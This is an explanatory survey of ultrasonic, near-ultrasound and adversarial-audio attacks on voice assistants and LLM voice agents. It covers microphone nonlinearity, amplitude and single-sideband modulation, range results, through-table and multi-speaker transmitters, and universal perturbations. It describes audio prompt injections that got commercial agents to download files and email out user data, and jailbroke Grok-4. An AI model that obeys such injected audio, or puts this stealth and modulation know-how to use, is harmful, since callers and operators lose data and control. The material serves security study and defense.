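# Ultrasonic and adversarial-noise attacks on voice agents, and their reach into telephone calls

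## From a caller's voice to a language model's input

A voice agent is software that listens to speech, uses a language model to decide what to do, and answers in speech. Companies run voice agents on customer-service lines, in apps and on websites, and many can also book appointments, look up records or send email. The agent receives a measured, filtered and compressed version of the sound on a call, which can differ from what a person hears. For about a decade, security researchers have exploited that difference with sounds that a machine turns into a command but that a person cannot hear, or hears as noise or music. Whether such an attack works, including over a telephone line, depends on what each stage between the caller and the language model lets through.

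### From air pressure to numbers

Speech is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns it into a varying voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, and a low-pass filter removes its high frequencies. A converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of values. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this process for assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Phones and laptops work in much the same way.

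Engineers call the measurements samples, and the sampling rate is the number of samples per second. A recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. A traditional telephone call has 8,000 samples a second, so it can't carry anything above 4 kHz, and in practice it carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. Speech recognisers, the models that turn audio into text, commonly work at 16 kHz, with a limit of 8 kHz. Web audio usually runs at 48 kHz, so its limit is 24 kHz, somewhat above the 20 kHz where human hearing ends. Speech has frequencies up to about 10 kHz, so both the phone call and the recogniser lose some of the voice.

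Frequencies above the limit can be recorded as lower ones, which is called aliasing. At 8,000 samples a second, a 5 kHz tone can produce the same numbers as a 3 kHz tone, and no later processing can tell them apart. The low-pass filter is meant to prevent this by removing the high tone before the converter measures the signal. It should also remove ultrasound (sound above 20 kHz), unless the microphone, which comes before the filter, has already turned it into ordinary speech frequencies. DolphinAttack, a 2017 demonstration, relied on a flaw in microphones that can cause this.

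A codec then compresses the speech samples for transmission and restores an approximation of them at the other end. Over the internet, the audio travels in small chunks, and *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) assumes that the channel will drop some of them. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce tutorial with working code, uses chunks of 20 milliseconds, or 320 samples at 16 kHz.

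At the far end, a small model performs voice activity detection, which estimates whether the audio contains speech. The detector in the Salesforce agent examines 32 milliseconds of audio at a time. After 700 milliseconds of silence, the software treats the caller's turn as finished and passes it on. A detector like this does not distinguish the caller's speech from speech on a radio in the caller's kitchen.

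### Cascaded and end-to-end agents

The next step depends on the agent's design. A cascaded agent links a speech recogniser, a text language model and a speech synthesiser in sequence. An end-to-end agent is built around an audio-language model, which takes audio as input without a transcript in between.

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, an overview of attacks on speech systems, describe what a recogniser does with a sentence. It cuts the audio into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and computes how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then regroups the frequencies on the mel scale, which imitates the ear. A frequency of f hertz sits at

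m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

On the mel scale, the first 1,000 Hz take up 1,000 units, but the range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz takes up only about 138, so fine distinctions at the top of the band are largely lost. A neural network then gives every possible character a probability in each frame, and a search procedure uses these probabilities to assemble a likely sequence of words. The language model receives only this sequence and none of the many other possible ones.

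So a plain cascade keeps the words and discards nearly everything else, including pitch, loudness, pace, the speaker's identity and the sounds in the room. A developer can recover some of this by adding modules that label emotion or background sound, as *X-Talk* (2025) does. The cascade also produces text at every step. Kim (2026), in *Introducing Eleven Realtime*, a product announcement from the voice company ElevenLabs, points out that this lets a developer tell a misheard word from a wrong decision. An end-to-end agent can keep the manner of speaking, but its developer loses the one point where a person or a filter could read the request before the model acts on it.

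A product's label is a poor guide to whether it is a cascade. ElevenLabs sells Eleven Realtime as "Speech to Speech", but it is a cascade. Qiu and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that all production voice agents were cascades, which is no longer true. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes a chained pipeline, a single model that interprets audio and answers in speech, and GPT-Live, which listens and talks at the same time while a separate backend reasons and uses tools. In one GPT-Live arrangement, the developer's application must write the backend's request, which OpenAI tells developers to prepare from transcript events and the application's own records. The model that talks to the caller then works from audio while the backend works from text, so an attacker can target two different interpretations of the same call.

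End-to-end models use less of the extra information they receive than one would think, according to Billa (2026). *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* compares each of three open audio-language models with a cascade in which Whisper, a widely used recogniser, feeds the same language model. One of the three, Ultravox, was almost indistinguishable from its cascade when sorting spoken news items by topic. Their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Erasing the part of the model's internal activity that predicts text reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task. Erasing the part that encodes pitch and loudness reduced Ultravox's accuracy at recognising emotion in natural speech by only about 3 percentage points, although another model, Qwen2-Audio, lost 18.

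These were fairly small models, and already old by the end of 2026. *AzeroS* (2026) also reports contrary evidence. Most end-to-end models did worse than cascades on VoiceBench, which mainly tests understanding of content, but better on the speech part of AIR-Bench, where emotion and speaking style help. The disagreement matters for security because an attack through tone of voice only works on a model that responds to tone. Billa's evidence suggests that such an attack would have little effect on some end-to-end agents.

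### Sound as tokens or as features

A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), normally one for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Audio has to be converted to the same form, and there are two main ways to do this.

With continuous features, a neural network called an encoder condenses the sound into vectors that go straight into the language model. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model whose software resamples all audio to 16 kHz and computes the strength of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder then reduces this to one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds, or about six per second of speech. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes a model that gets ten per second. Because of the resampling, nothing above 8 kHz reaches the Qwen encoder, even if a web connection delivers frequencies up to 24 kHz. An ultrasonic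 command can therefore reach the encoder only if something earlier in the chain has already shifted it down to speech frequencies.

Discrete tokens require one more step, in which the system replaces each sound vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook of typical vectors. It then gives the language model the number of that entry as if it were a piece of text. Developers make the codebook by clustering the output of an existing encoder or, as *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) explains, by training a neural codec with this replacement step built in. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model from the Korean company NAVER that has a codebook of 6,561 entries and uses 25 tokens a second. This is about 320 bits a second, compared with 256,000 for ordinary 16-bit audio at 16 kHz. The model takes both tokens and continuous features as input, because the tokens are compact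 and easier to generate, while the features preserve prosody (the pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm of speech).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this rounding in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* by giving the same language models both forms, made by the same encoders. The models recognised a speaker's emotion with 36 to 40% accuracy from discrete tokens and 57 to 66% from continuous features. They identified phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words, better from the tokens. In this comparison, rounding removed much more information about how something was said than about what was said.

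### How people and model come to differ

Some attacks use ultrasound, which people cannot hear. Others use near-ultrasound, from about 17 to 22 kHz, which is inaudible to most adults but can be played by ordinary loudspeakers.

In other attacks, people hear a sound but no words. Abdullah and colleagues report that attackers have altered recordings, including music and noise, to make a recogniser produce a sentence the attackers chose. Researchers call the result adversarial audio, meaning audio that an optimisation procedure has changed until a model interprets it as something people do not hear. The ordinary recording that hides the change is called the cover audio.

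Even when people hear the words correctly, the model may also react to something else, such as an angry or urgent tone, a voice that resembles someone the system trusts, or a slight alteration beneath clear speech. A plain cascade blocks most of the influence of tone on the language model because the transcript does not record tone. It does not protect the model against an inaudible command, which the recogniser will transcribe like any other.

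### Who makes the sound, and what they know

The simplest attacker is the caller. Callers choose everything they send, can try again after a failure, and don't need to hide the attack from anyone nearby, though a human may review the call later.

An attacker near an innocent caller has a harder job. The sound has to cross the room, enter a microphone the attacker does not control, and still work after mixing with the caller's speech and passing over the phone line, all without the caller noticing.

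An attacker who makes a recording may never be near the call. Someone else can play it aloud or upload it, and an upload bypasses the room and the microphone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, give the examples of a meeting recording that a user wants transcribed and a clip that an agent fetches from a web page on its own. They also include online meetings, where a participant can send altered audio live. The attacker doesn't know the user's request, so the altered sound has to work whatever the user asks.

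Two terms from text-based AI security also apply to voice agents. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give content it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material a model processes, so that it follows them instead of its user or operator. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two by attacker, who is the user in a jailbreak and an outsider able to alter only the audio data in the injections they study. This distinction is less clear for telephone agents, because the caller is the user but the agent works for a business. A caller who slips in an instruction to override the business's rules is injecting a prompt against the operator, without necessarily asking for any forbidden content. Audio blurs the distinction further because the request and the material to be processed can arrive in the same stream of sound.

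Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker has its internals and can calculate how each small change to the sound would move the output. Abdullah and colleagues write the task as a minimisation:

minimise over δ: ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + c · ‖δ‖

Here x is the original recording, δ the change, f the model and y the output the attacker wants. The first term measures how far the model's output is from y. The second penalises large changes, and c sets how heavily. The attacker runs the model, adjusts δ a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats until the model outputs y. With discrete tokens, rounding to a codebook entry prevents the attacker from calculating that direction directly, but Chen and colleagues found a way to approximate it.

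A black-box attacker has no such access. The attacker can send the target many queries and estimate the effect of each change from the answers, or optimise the sound on a different model and hope that it transfers. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found that sounds optimised against speech recognisers almost never transferred, even between two copies of a system trained separately on the same data with the same settings. Attacks on the fixed signal processing in front of the model needed less knowledge of the target. Transfer has since become easier because some companies publish the model behind a product, or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues prepared their audio on their own machines and used it successfully against commercial agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. Their result is weak evidence about whether the attack would work against a vendor that publishes no models.

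How much an attacker gains from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. If a system only transcribes or chats, a wrong input produces a wrong sentence, which somebody may notice. The Salesforce tutorial's example is a hospital receptionist with five tools, including one that cancels appointments and one that retrieves patient information. Its language model receives the conversation and a description of the tools. When the model returns a tool call, the software executes it, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The caller hears an answer only when the model returns text, so a false sentence at the start can trigger several actions before the caller hears anything. Chen and colleagues got the commercial agents to run searches, download files from a source the attacker controlled and email out the user's information.

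OpenAI's instructions for GPT-Live make the developer's application responsible for checking permissions and any required user confirmation before it runs a custom tool. A permission check would stop the receptionist from opening a record the caller has no right to see, but it would still let the receptionist cancel the caller's own appointment, because the caller is entitled to request that, even though in this case the caller did not.

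## How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

A caller's own microphone can pick up a request that the caller never made. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) used ultrasound to give spoken commands to phones, a smart speaker and a car. The attack needs no software on the target and no physical contact with it. The microphone converts the ultrasound into speech, so the recogniser receives something close to an ordinary voice recording.

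### Why the filter comes too late

An ideal microphone is linear, meaning that twice the air pressure gives exactly twice the voltage and the output contains only the frequencies that went in. Real microphones come close to this for speech, but a small part of their output is proportional to the square of the input, an effect called microphone nonlinearity. The squared part hardly matters at the loudness of normal speech. But if the pressure rises tenfold, the linear part rises tenfold and the squared part a hundredfold, so a very loud sound can make the squared part significant.

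When two tones enter the microphone together, squaring creates new tones at the sum and difference of their frequencies. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) gives the example of tones at 25 and 30 kHz, both inaudible. Their difference is 5 kHz, which is within the range of speech.

The difference tone arises in the microphone's membrane and amplifier, before the signal reaches the low-pass filter. The filter removes the tones at 25 and 30 kHz but passes the 5 kHz difference tone, as it would any speech frequency. A better filter would prevent aliasing but can't help here, because it can't separate the difference tone from a 5 kHz tone that came through the air.

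### Putting a voice on a carrier

To send a voice this way, the attacker uses amplitude modulation, the method of AM radio. A steady high tone, the carrier, grows louder and softer in step with the voice. Write m(t) for the original voice signal, or baseband, and f_c for the frequency of the carrier. The loudspeaker then plays

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πf_c t)

and Zhang and colleagues model the microphone as

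output = A·s + B·s²

Here A is the ordinary gain and B, which is much smaller, sets the strength of the squared part. Because cos²x = ½(1 + cos 2x), the squared part becomes

B·s² = (B/2) · (1 + m)² · (1 + cos(4πf_c t))

The A·s term stays close to the carrier frequency, and everything multiplied by cos(4πf_c t) sits close to twice that frequency. The low-pass filter removes both and leaves

(B/2) · (1 + 2m + m²) = B/2 + B·m + (B/2)·m²

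The constant B/2 is a steady voltage and makes no sound. The B·m term is the original voice, back at its original frequencies. The m² term is unwanted distortion.

If a single 1 kHz tone replaces the voice on a 25 kHz carrier, the sound in the air consists of the carrier and two outer tones, at 24 and 26 kHz, each with half the carrier's amplitude. Squaring produces the sums and differences of these frequencies. The sums all lie between 48 and 52 kHz, and the filter removes them. The carrier is 1 kHz away from each outer tone, and these two differences add up to the intended 1 kHz tone in the recording, with amplitude B. The outer tones are 2 kHz apart, so the recording also contains an unwanted 2 kHz tone of amplitude B/4.

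The "1 +" in the formula means that the loudspeaker plays the plain carrier along with the modulated voice. If it plays only m·cos(2πf_c t), squaring and filtering leave only the m² term, and a 1 kHz tone comes out at 2 kHz. Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury (2017), in *BackDoor*, worked through this case and considered it harmless for sending data, since a receiver can look for the message at twice the frequency. It would garble speech, because squaring a voice doubles each of its frequencies and also mixes every pair of them.

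That mixture remains underneath the voice when the carrier is present. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) calculated it for a short command to Alexa in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, which shares its title with Song and Mittal's paper. The mixture was weak compared with the voice and mostly overlapped it in frequency, so recognisers still decoded the command. Some of the mixture fell at very low frequencies, where natural speech has almost no energy, and a defender can look for it there.

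An attacker can reduce the distortion by modulating the carrier less deeply. If the peak of m is d instead of 1, the intended tone shrinks in proportion to d and the unwanted one in proportion to d², so the ratio of unwanted to intended falls from 1/4 to d/4. But this also makes the intended tone weaker relative to the background noise. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, deeper modulation generally worked better, except where the distortion grew enough to damage the words.

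The whole signal also has to stay above human hearing. A voice with frequencies up to w, carried on ultrasound at frequency f_c, produces a signal from f_c − w to f_c + w, so f_c − w must exceed 20 kHz. For a voice that reaches 6 kHz, the carrier has to be above 26 kHz. A voice with a narrower range is easier to hide because the signal doesn't extend as far down towards audible frequencies.

### BackDoor and the first spoken commands

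Engineers already knew that amplifiers were nonlinear. BackDoor, which Roy and his co-authors presented in June 2017, showed that this nonlinearity was strong enough in ordinary microphones to be useful. They opened up a microphone circuit, played a 60 kHz tone from an ultrasonic loudspeaker, and could clearly see the tone in the signal before the filter. The membrane was therefore moving at frequencies far above those the device could record. They then played tones at 45 and 50 kHz to phones, a smartwatch, a camera, a laptop and hearing aids. The recordings from all of them contained a 5 kHz tone, which they called a "shadow".

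Roy and colleagues used the shadow to send data, at 4 kilobits a second over one metre, and to jam hidden microphones with noise that people in the room could not hear. Seven listeners and a speech recogniser made out fewer than 15% of 2,000 words in the jammed recordings. The researchers did not try to imitate a voice. They warned that a robber could silently jam every phone in a building to stop people from calling for help.

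Loudspeakers, like microphones, are nonlinear, so one that plays amplitude-modulated ultrasound recovers part of the message and plays it audibly. This problem has shaped later attacks. BackDoor avoided it by changing the carrier's frequency instead of its loudness and playing a second ultrasonic tone from a separate loudspeaker, so that the two sounds mixed only inside the microphone.

Song and Mittal published an attack using full spoken commands in August 2017, about two months before Zhang and colleagues presented theirs at a conference. The two groups worked independently but used the same kind of signal, a modulated voice with the carrier added. In a closed meeting room, an Android phone three metres from the loudspeaker turned on airplane mode in all 50 attempts. An Amazon Echo two metres away added milk to a shopping list in 40 of 50. Song and Mittal attribute the Echo's shorter range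 to the plastic over its microphone. They describe the commands as inaudible, but Roy, Shen and colleagues wrote the following year that the attack reached ten feet (about three metres) only by becoming partly audible.

### Sixteen devices in 2017

Zhang and colleagues first tested microphones on their own. They put a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier and played it to an electret microphone taken from a headphone and to one of the tiny silicon (MEMS) microphones found in nearly all phones. The 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both before any filtering, though it was weaker in the electret one. The test confirmed that a microphone can recover a tone from a high-frequency carrier, but not that the attack was silent, because the signal extended down to 18 kHz, which some young people can hear.

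A voice is harder to recover than a tone. To test how much of a voice survives, researchers used a Samsung phone to record the word "Hey" twice, once from an ordinary loudspeaker and once from ultrasound. They compared each recording with the original using a standard measure of distortion, where lower scores are better and speech recognisers can usually handle anything below 8. The ordinary recording scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic one scored 7.6, just within that limit.

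They then attacked 16 device models running seven recognition systems: Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana, Samsung's S Voice, Huawei's HiVoice and the voice search in Google's Chrome browser. An Audi Q3 car had its own voice control. An attempt counted as a success only if every word of the transcript matched the command. The table gives the greatest distances at which attacks succeeded on 12 of the models, in an office with about 55 decibels of background noise. For the command column, the experimenters first activated the assistant by hand.

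| Device (2017 or earlier) | Assistant | Command | Wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| iPad mini 4 | Siri | 92 cm | 51 cm |
| Nexus 7 | Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone SE | Siri | 30 cm | 25 cm |
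| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | built in | 10 cm | not applicable |
| iPhone 6s | Siri | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | failed | 2 cm |

Commands got through on 15 of the 16 models, and the wake word worked on all 14 that used one. Zhang and colleagues write at one point that the commands worked on all the hardware they tested, but their results show that the commands failed on the iPhone 6 Plus. The distances matter more than the count. Only three models accepted a command from more than a metre away, and the median among the 15 was 31 cm. Comparisons between devices are rough because the commands differed. Phones had to transcribe a ten-digit number without a mistake, while the Echo only had to recognize a request to open the back door.

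Attacks on Siri worked from up to 175 cm away on one Apple device and failed completely on another. The recogniser was much the same throughout, so most of this variation must come from the microphones, amplifiers and filters. The iPhone 4s responded to carriers anywhere from 20 to 42 kHz, while some other models responded at only one or a few frequencies. Two iPhone SEs of the same specification had similar maximum ranges of 30 and 21 cm. An attacker could therefore buy the same model as the target's and practise on it, but would have to guess if the model were unknown.

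The square-law model does not fully explain recordings from the Nexus 7. When Zhang and colleagues sent it a 400 Hz tone, the recording also contained tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz. The m² term accounts for an 800 Hz tone a quarter as strong as the intended one, but squaring cannot produce a tone at 1,200 Hz. The researchers suspected further nonlinearity in the audio circuits. At the lowest carrier frequencies, both extra tones were stronger than the intended one, and the recogniser no longer understood commands.

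The language of the command made little difference. An Apple Watch 20 cm from the loudspeaker received three phrases in English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish, ten times each. Average recognition rates for the three phrases were 100%, 96% and 98%.

Once a device accepted an injected command, the attacker could do whatever the assistant allowed. The researchers got Siri to start a FaceTime call, which would let whoever answered watch and listen to the phone's surroundings. They had Google Now turn on airplane mode to cut a phone off from its network, made an Echo play music, and changed the navigation in the Audi. They also list opening a malicious website and sending false messages in the owner's name. The assistants of 2017 matched a transcript to a fixed set of functions without using a language model, so an attacker could use only those functions.

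### Getting past the wake word

An attacker first has to wake the assistant. The Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone. Siri was harder to wake because its owner trained it on their own voice, and it checked who was saying "Hey Siri". It checked only the wake word, so the command that followed could be in any voice.

An attacker who steals a phone without knowing its owner can try many voices in the hope that one is similar enough to the owner's. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Siri on an iPhone 4s with a synthetic voice from Google, then trying "Hey Siri" in 89 other synthetic voices from nine text-to-speech systems. Of these, 35 (39%) woke the phone. All 89 worked for the command that followed, a request to call a number.

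Their other method suits an attacker who has recordings of the owner talking, but none of the wake word. "Hey Siri" has six phonemes, all common. The researchers cut the sounds for "Hey" from "he" and "cake" and those for "Siri" from "city" and "carry", then joined them. They made one version from separate words and another from short everyday sentences, and both woke the phone.

In both tests the "owner" was a synthetic voice, and the phone was a model from 2011. The results show that Siri's check was loose at the time, but they don't give a success rate against a human owner. A customer-service agent on a telephone line has no wake word and listens from the moment it answers, so an attacker near the caller can skip the wake-word step, which took Zhang and colleagues the most ingenuity.

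### Distance, noise and the assistant's reply

Short range was the attack's main weakness. The ultrasound in the device tests measured 125 decibels at 10 cm from the loudspeaker. For perfect recognition of a command to call a ten-digit number, the Apple Watch needed about 106 decibels and the Galaxy S6 Edge about 114. In open air, doubling the distance halves the sound pressure of both ultrasound and an ordinary voice, but the voice recovered from ultrasound drops to a quarter because it depends on the square of the pressure.

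Song and Mittal increased the power to their loudspeaker by a factor of 2.6, and the range for the Android phone grew by a factor of 1.6, from 2.2 to 3.5 metres. This is almost exactly the square root of the increase in power, as expected if the microphone needs a fixed sound pressure and that pressure is inversely proportional to distance. At this rate, doubling the range takes four times the power.

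More power soon makes the attack audible because the loudspeaker also begins to recover the voice, as BackDoor had found. Roy and colleagues confirmed this in 2018 by having five volunteers stand at marked points in their building and rate how loud the leaking sound was. They estimated that DolphinAttack could reach an Echo silently from up to about five feet away, then designed a transmitter with many loudspeakers to extend that range. They did not determine whether ultrasound at still higher power would trigger the same effect inside the human ear.

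Equipment also limited the attacks. Most of the 2017 results came from a laboratory signal generator and a specialised ultrasonic loudspeaker. When Zhang and colleagues used only a phone to play the sound, they placed the phone 2 cm from an Apple Watch, and at some of the carrier frequencies that worked, part of the signal fell below 20 kHz and sounded like crickets. Adding a small amplifier, an ultrasonic transducer and a battery, which together cost less than $3, extended the range to 27 cm. That might be enough for someone brushing past a victim in a crowd. They suggested that attackers might also hide commands in online videos for the victim's own loudspeaker to play. Later researchers made attacks work with ordinary loudspeakers.

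Background noise disrupted longer commands most. Zhang and colleagues played recorded background sound at set levels while attacking an Apple Watch. At office levels, 55 to 65 decibels, the watch recognised both "Hey Siri" and "turn on airplane mode" every time. At café levels, 65 to 75 decibels, recognition of the command fell to 80%. At street levels, 75 to 85 decibels, the watch recognised the wake word 90% of the time but the command only 30%. The command has four words, and the researchers counted a mistake in any one of them as a failure. In practice an assistant may act on "airplane" alone, so these figures understate the risk for some commands. They also suggest that an instruction several sentences long, such as one that might redirect a language model, would rarely have arrived intact with the methods of 2017.

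An assistant that answers aloud can alert the user to the attack. Zhang and colleagues proposed using the first injected commands to dim the screen and turn down the volume. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes a system that automatically mutes the assistant, gives the command, checks that it worked and restores the volume. With each command sent five times, the full sequence succeeded in 47 of 50 runs. Muting is less useful against an agent on a phone call, because the caller is holding the handset and expects a reply. A sudden silence or an answer to a question nobody asked would be noticeable, though perhaps only after the agent had acted.

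### Newer microphones

The devices in the table are at least nine years old, so their results are not direct evidence about phones on sale today. Later tests found the same weakness in newer hardware. The metamaterials study covered twelve devices, including the iPhone 12, 13 and 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. It reports that a single command, sent from a purpose-built transmitter working at around 40 kHz, succeeded 76% of the time at 8.85 metres.

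In *Learning Normality is Enough*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) collected more than 383,000 test recordings from 24 smart devices for a detector of inaudible commands. They found that the traces an attack leaves in a recording vary by device, much as the usable distances and carrier frequencies had in 2017.

*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about the filter. The researchers sent speech carried on near-ultrasound to an iPhone 14 Pro, a Redmi Note 12 and a commercial Hikvision microphone. The Redmi's recordings kept the near-ultrasound. The iPhone and the Hikvision microphone filtered out almost all of it, which removed the visible evidence of the attack, but their recordings still contained the recovered speech. The researchers then used the recordings to put forbidden requests to the language model Grok-4. It failed to refuse 78% of the requests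 recorded on each of the two devices that filtered, and 68% of those recorded on the Redmi.

The newest phones in these studies, the iPhone 14 Pro and the Redmi Note 12, date from 2022, and manufacturers may have changed their microphones since. Hardware can make a large difference. In the 2017 tests, even the wake word worked on the iPhone 6 Plus only from 2 cm, but the next large iPhone tested, the iPhone 7 Plus, accepted commands from 18 cm. A resistant model's successors may therefore not be resistant.

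## From short commands to full prompts: ultrasonic attacks after 2017

The attacks of 2017 worked over short distances and needed a clear path through the air and, usually, a special loudspeaker. They delivered a few words to a device whose owner was not talking. Researchers have since overcome each of these limits, though rarely more than one or two in the same experiment. By 2026, one team was sending whole spoken prompts to language models from an ordinary loudspeaker four metres away.

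### More range from many loudspeakers

Playing the ultrasound louder extends the range, but above a certain volume the loudspeaker's own nonlinearity makes the command audible. Roy, Shen and colleagues avoided this with a transmitter called LipRead, which splits the signal across loudspeakers so that no single one receives enough of it to rebuild the voice.

Squaring recovers the voice by multiplying the carrier with the modulated voice, and a loudspeaker that plays both does this multiplication itself. Suppose instead that one loudspeaker plays only the carrier, cos(2πf_c t), and a second plays only m(t)·cos(2πf_c t). Leaving out the gains, squaring then produces these audible leaks:

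first loudspeaker: 1/2
second loudspeaker: m²/2

The first is a constant and makes no sound. The second is the distortion term, a noise too garbled for anyone to make out the command. The target's microphone receives both signals, squares their sum and recovers m.

Played loudly, the garbled noise would still attract attention. Roy and his co-authors therefore cut the voice into frequency bands and gave each band its own loudspeakers. Squaring mixes only frequencies that the same loudspeaker plays, so each leak is weaker and covers a narrower range. Part of it also falls at very low frequencies, where human hearing is poor. The leaks still add up in the room, so the team chose the boundaries between the bands, f₁ to f_{N−1}, by solving

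maximise over f₁, …, f_{N−1}: min over f of [T(f) − L(f)]

Here T(f) is the quietest sound a person can hear at frequency f, and L(f) is the total leak. The procedure finds the frequency where the leak is closest to audible and makes the gap between L(f) and T(f) there as large as possible.

The finished transmitter had 61 small ultrasonic loudspeakers. Thirty played the voice, split into six bands, and 31 played the carrier. The researchers sent 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to phones, against 130 background noises. The Echo still responded to its wake word half the time at 24 feet (7.3 metres). The maximum range was 27 feet for an iPhone 5S and 30 feet for a Samsung S6. Complete commands did not carry quite as far, because every word had to come through correctly. Splitting the voice into bands reduced the leak from almost 5 decibels above the threshold of hearing to between 5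 and 10 decibels below it.

The researchers said that only the amplifier's power limited the range. The attack worked from outside a house through open windows, but failed when the doors and windows were closed.

### Through the table

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *SurfingAttack*, sent the ultrasound through the table under the phone to avoid obstacles in the air. They fixed a piezoelectric transducer, which flexes when the voltage across it changes, to the table's underside. Its vibrations spread in every direction as guided waves, which the tabletop's upper and lower surfaces keep inside the table. Objects on the table do not block these waves. The researchers chose a type of wave that moves the surface mostly up and down, so that more of the vibration would reach the phone. The phone's microphone then recovered the command in the usual way.

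The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and through three of four kinds of table: metal, glass and medium-density fibreboard (MDF). On metal it reached 30 feet, the length of the longest table the team could get.

Yan and colleagues also found a way to hold a conversation with the assistant. Their first command turned its volume down so far that people nearby would hardly notice its replies, while a microphone hidden under the table still picked them up. In one demonstration, the assistant read out a passcode from a text message. In another, it placed a phone call, and the attacker used a synthetic copy of the owner's voice, sent to the phone through the table, to talk to the person at the other end.

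Solids distort a command more than air does because waves of different frequencies travel through them at different speeds, an effect called dispersion. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) approximates the speed as proportional to the square root of the frequency. By this estimate, a component at 24 kHz travels about 7% faster than one at 21 kHz, so the parts of a word drift apart on a long table. SUAD compensates by applying the opposite distortion before sending the command. An array of microphones locates the phone from the thud when its owner puts it down. A speech model then generates the command in the owner's voice from about five seconds of recorded speech and adjusts it for the distance and the table's material.

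The median success rate on six phones was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for full commands. One was a Samsung Galaxy S24, released in 2024, so the weakness in microphones persisted at least until then.

Liu and colleagues also rebuilt SurfingAttack for comparison. On steel, their version succeeded at least half the time only up to 49 cm, against 121 cm for SUAD. The original SurfingAttack team had reported 30 feet on metal, almost 19 times the range of the rebuilt version. The tables, phones and equipment differed, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The two SurfingAttack figures are too far apart to treat either as the technique's general range.

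### The victim's own loudspeaker

These attacks all required the attacker to bring a transmitter. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) describes NUIT, an attack that uses loudspeakers the victim already owns. It hides a command in the sound of an app, a video or a web page, so the attacker can be anywhere.

Consumer audio equipment does not reliably play sound above about 22 kHz, and Xia and colleagues treated everything above 16 kHz as inaudible, which left them a band 6 kHz wide. Ordinary amplitude modulation of a voice that reaches 6 kHz needs a band 12 kHz wide, because the signal extends equally far above and below the carrier. The signal would have reached down to 10 kHz, which people can easily hear.

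NUIT therefore uses single-sideband modulation, which sends the frequencies on only one side of the carrier. For a 1 kHz tone, this leaves one outer tone instead of two. The microphone still produces the 1 kHz difference between that tone and the carrier, but not the unwanted 2 kHz tone, which requires both outer tones. Some distortion remains because a real voice contains many frequencies, which still mix with one another.

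The loudspeaker and the microphone can belong to different devices, as when a computer plays a web page near a smart speaker. The greatest distance between them was 4.6 metres. A phone's loudspeaker can also be used to attack its own microphone, but this is harder because assistants turn down the device's playback after detecting the wake word, to pick up the user's voice. The command has to arrive before that happens. The assistant's spoken reply can also alert the user to the attack. Siri has a separate volume setting for its replies, so an attacker can silence them and keep playing the attack. Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana used the same volume for both.

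NUIT failed on the iPhone 6 Plus, the only phone that had resisted every DolphinAttack command in 2017. Xia and colleagues traced the failure to an amplifier with unusually low gain, which weakens the microphone's nonlinearity. They did not recommend copying the design, because it also makes the phone worse at picking up normal speech.

### Talking over the user

These attacks work best when nobody is speaking to the device, but a person on the phone to a voice agent speaks often. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) sent ultrasonic commands to four phones, with and without ordinary speech playing from a loudspeaker, and transcribed the recordings with Microsoft's Azure recogniser. The transcripts differed from the attacker's commands in 10.8% of characters when the commands were played alone and in 96% when speech was playing too, although the ultrasound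 was at least 20 decibels louder than the speech.

Their solution, VRIFLE, uses ultrasound to deliver adversarial audio instead of a spoken command. Makers of adversarial audio normally have to keep their changes small so that people don't notice them. An inaudible change can be as large as the equipment allows, so VRIFLE drops the size penalty and searches for a single sound δ that works whatever the user says:

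minimise over δ: average of ℓ(f(x + h∗δ + n), y)

Here x is the user's speech, f the recogniser, y the text the attacker wants and ℓ the remaining error. The term h∗δ is the sound as it comes out of the microphone, and n is noise that the ultrasonic carrier leaves in the recording. The average covers many spoken commands, starting times and transmitter positions.
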